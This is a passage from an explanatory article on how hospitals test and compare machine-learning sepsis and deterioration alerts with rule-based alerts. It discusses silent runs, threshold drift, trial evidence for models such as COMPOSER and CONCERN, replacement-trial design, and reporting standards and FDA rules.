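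Smaller hospitals need longer silent runs because they see fewer cases. If the invented hospital sees 10,000 patients a year, six months of data for setting the threshold and another six for testing it would give 250 cases in each period. Chance would typically shift a measured sensitivity of 80% by about 2.5 percentage points in each period.

Some hospitals already rely on an alert and can't turn it off for a test. This was true of the four health systems in the multicentre study, so they let the new version of the Epic model trigger the alerts and kept the old version running in the background. A hospital with a working rule can instead keep the rule live and run the model in the background, although the rule's measured sensitivity may then be too low for the reason given earlier.

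The silencing settings are part of the system, just as the threshold is. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a deterioration model that updates every 20 minutes and silences a patient's alerts for six hours after each one. Shortening that period to two hours would produce more alerts at the same threshold.

After the alerts go live, the quickest warning sign is a change in the share of patients flagged, because staff can count flags without waiting for diagnoses. The invented model flags 21.1% of patients, or about 42 of every 200 seen in a week. With only chance variation, the weekly count would be between 31 and 54 in about 95% of weeks. If missing blood tests lowered the scores as they did at the second hospital, the model would flag only about 30 patients a week. Over four weeks, the total would fall from about 169 to 119, too large a drop to explain by chance.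 Only about 40 cases would occur in those four weeks, too few to show reliably that sensitivity had fallen from 80% to 70%.

A steady number of flags doesn't prove the match still holds, since the model could be flagging the wrong patients. The hospital also has to review missed cases and the share of flags that are correct. This gets harder once alerts affect treatment, and the multicentre study notes that there is no standard solution. Its researchers checked that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the new version went live. Hiding the alerts on a few wards would give a more direct comparison, if the hospital considers that acceptable.

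A software update can make an old threshold useless. Epic recommended a threshold of 6 for the first version of its sepsis model and 25 for initial tests of the second. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, the second version's score peaked at 13 or higher in a quarter of stays. A hospital that kept a threshold of 6 after the update would therefore flag at least a quarter of its patients, compared with about 14% at a threshold of 25.

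### From an alert to a better outcome

An alert helps a patient only if staff don't already know about the danger, the alert arrives in time, and it leads to treatment that works. Suppose all 500 cases at the invented hospital would deteriorate without help. For each system, staff are unaware of the danger in 60% of the cases it flags, and 80% of the flags for those cases arrive in time. Staff act on 70% of these timely flags, and treatment prevents deterioration in 20% of the patients they treat.

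| | Rule | Model, same response | Model, better response | Model, better response but later flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Danger not already known | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Flag in time | 192 | 192 | 192 | 168 |
| Staff act | 134 | 134 | 154 | 134 |
| Deterioration prevented | 27 | 27 | 31 | 27 |

At matched sensitivity, the model raises 1,140 fewer false alarms, but fewer false alarms don't by themselves prevent deterioration. If staff trust the model more and act on 80% of its timely flags instead of 70%, they prevent about four more cases. If only 70% of its flags arrive in time instead of 80%, that benefit disappears. The flags could arrive late, since Edelson and colleagues found that eCART's median warning came 9 hours later than that of NEWS at nearly the same sensitivity.

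Even halving false alarms might not change how staff respond. At the invented hospital, it would cut them from 2,850 to 1,425 and raise PPV from 12% to 22%. Nearly four in five flags would still be false, and a nurse who had learned to doubt the alerts might not notice the difference. A strict protocol could also keep the response the same, because nurses who must request an urgent review for every flag will do so whether or not they trust it. Fewer false alarms would then save staff time, but patients would benefit only if staff could use that time for other care.

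Alerts can also be so rare that reducing them matters little. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied the COMPOSER sepsis model in two emergency departments in San Diego. The model sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month, so halving that number would have spared them less than one. Nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately in more than half of cases and closed only 5.9% of alerts without giving a response.

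### Trials and before-and-after studies

*Real-time machine learning-assisted sepsis alert enhances the timeliness of antibiotic administration*, by Kijpaisalratana, Saoraya and colleagues, reports a cluster-randomized trial, which assigns groups instead of individual patients to each type of care. According to a summary by Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025) in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of patients in a single emergency department received antibiotics within an hour of triage with the model's alert, compared with 60% under standard care, or one more patient for every 12 or 13.

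The researchers reportedly set the model's threshold so that its sensitivity was close to that of SIRS, which would make the trial especially relevant to a matched comparison. But the control was standard care, not an automated SIRS alert shown to staff in the same way. The trial therefore supports using the model's alert but does not show how much of the benefit a SIRS alert could have provided.

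A model with poor accuracy can still speed up treatment. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomized study from 2019, three years before Epic released the second version. The final analysis included 598 emergency patients. Staff received alerts for 285 of them, and the system silenced the alerts for the other 313 but recorded when they would have appeared. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner, and Boussina and colleagues note that this group also did better on a measure of days spent alive and out of hospital. The result comes from one centre, but it shows that a low AUROC elsewhere doesn't rule out a benefit. An alert that misses many cases can still help by prompting staff to treat other patients sooner.

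COMPOSER's evaluation was a before-and-after study of 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 treated before the alert began and 1,152 after. After the alert began, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with 11.4% expected without it, a reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or about 22 deaths over five months. But mortality before the alert was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points, more than half of the estimated benefit, depend on a forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. The forecast adjusted for differences between patients and for trends over time, and it may be right. The reduction was statistically significant at one of the two hospitals.

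Boussina and colleagues also found that patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor. For one example patient, the expected time to antibiotics was 7.7 hours, compared with 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. The alert may have sped up treatment, but nurses were probably more likely to notify doctors about patients who were obviously ill and would have received antibiotics sooner anyway. The study didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics, which is important when comparing false alarms.

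Nahass and colleagues (2026) evaluated the RWJBarnabas programme described earlier, which linked the Epic Deterioration Index to automatic calls to rapid response teams. According to Rutgers Health, the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, with no significant increase in transfers to intensive care. The odds of death fell by 24% when calculated from unadjusted mortality rates, and by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. Differences between the patients treated before and after the programme began therefore seem to explain about a quarter of the unadjusted improvement.

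The hospitals changed many things besides the score. Becker's Hospital Review reports that they checked how often alerts fired at their main hospital, adjusted for oversensitivity and set the highest alert level at a score of 60. They also chose to send alerts to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse.

Another study of the same index found a change in the opposite direction. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above an alert threshold with those just below it. These patients should be similar except that only one group triggers the alert. The main outcome combined rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. According to the summary of its findings, the alerts reduced this outcome by 10.4 percentage points in a study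 of 9,938 patients at one hospital.

Rapid response calls were part of the treatment at RWJBarnabas, so more of them were expected, while in the regression discontinuity study fewer calls were a sign of success. Both interpretations can be right, because the effect on calls depends on whom the alert summons. If it brings the ward's own nurses and doctors together early, the patient may never need the rapid response team, but if it calls that team directly, the number of calls will rise even when care improves. A hospital should therefore decide in advance whether it expects more or fewer calls, and measure deaths and cardiac arrests separately.

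CONCERN provides the largest randomized result here. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that its model produces an hourly risk score from patterns in nurses' records, such as how often and when they assess a patient. The trial randomized 74 hospital units in two health systems. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the alerts, compared with 0.95% in units without them, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that the trial covered 60,893 hospital stays and that stays were 11.2% shorter with the alerts.

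These results complicate the earlier warning about models that only detect what staff already suspect. A nurse who checks a patient more often may already be worried and might learn nothing new from CONCERN's score, but a doctor who hasn't seen the patient still could. When a hospital tests whether a model provides new information, it should consider who will receive the alert. Liu, a commentator on the trial, welcomes the system but advises hospitals to expand their intensive care capacity before adopting one like it.

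The control units in CONCERN ran the system silently, according to Syfrah's copy of the trial's registry entry. This design is a good way to measure the effect of showing the alerts, but it doesn't compare them with NEWS alerts. None of the trials or before-and-after studies described here used a rule's alerts as a dedicated control. They show what can happen when a hospital adds a model to its care, but not what can happen when it replaces a rule with a model.

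Combining separate trials doesn't fill this gap. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* pools studies of learned and rule-based sepsis alerts, but the control groups received no alerts. Critical Care Reviews describes a trial in which the intervention was an automated qSOFA alert. If a trial of a model showed a larger benefit than a separate trial of a rule, the reason could be sicker patients, better staff training or a faster response team.

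### A trial of replacement

A trial of replacing the automated rule with the model would randomly assign half of the wards to receive alerts from the rule and half to receive alerts from the model. Researchers would set the model's threshold in advance to match the rule's local sensitivity. The alerts would look the same, go to the same staff and call for the same response. Both systems would run on every ward, with one system's results hidden, so that researchers could check whether their sensitivities still matched.

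If the hospital has too few wards for that design, it could use a stepped-wedge trial, in which every ward starts with the rule and switches to the model at a randomly assigned time. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* used this design to introduce model-based alerts in four children's emergency departments over five 10-week periods. The analysis has to separate the effects of the switch from those of seasonal changes and other improvements in care.

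Deaths or deteriorations would be a poor main outcome for a trial at matched sensitivity. In the invented example, a better response to the model reduces deterioration from 473 to 469 per 10,000 patients. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take more than 4 million patients per group, before allowing for similarities among patients on the same ward. A trial of the rule against no alert would need only about 100,000 per group, because the expected difference is 27 per 10,000.

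Staff time is a more practical main outcome, since fewer false alarms should reduce it directly. Researchers could add a non-inferiority margin for treatment delays and track deaths as a safety check. A trial designed to detect a rise in prompt antibiotic treatment from 60% to 68% would need about 560 patients with sepsis in each group, before allowing for clustering. Researchers should also count unnecessary tests and treatments among patients without the condition.

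A hospital that wants to save more lives with the same staff could instead match on the number of patients flagged. The hypothetical model would then find 448 cases rather than 400. Assuming the same response as before, that would prevent about three more deteriorations per 10,000 patients, so a trial would still have to be very large to detect the difference.

### Reporting standards and US regulation

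Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, researchers should explain how they chose any threshold that turns a risk estimate into a classification. They should also describe the patients, the outcome, how they handled missing data and the measures they used to compare models. The multicentre study of the Epic model and the study by Dutta and colleagues both followed the checklist.

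STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers studies of the diagnostic accuracy of AI systems. It builds on the older STARD checklist, which asks researchers to say whether they chose each cut-off in advance or while exploring the data, and to cross-tabulate the test's results against the true diagnoses. A paper can follow both checklists and still compare a model with a rule at different sensitivities, because neither requires matching. If the paper gives full cross-tabulations at several cut-offs, readers can work out an approximate match. For a confidence interval on the difference, they would also need the counts of patients on whom the model and the rule disagreed.

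In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on which clinical decision support software counts as a medical device. Some software is exempt if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Staff have little time to do this for an urgent alert, so a model that warns of sepsis or sudden deterioration is likely to count as a device.

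The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's methods, data and validation results in plain language to support independent review. The recommendations in its guidance don't include comparing the software with an existing rule at matched sensitivity or specificity. The most common route to clearance requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so a developer can get clearance without showing that the model outperforms a hospital's current rule.
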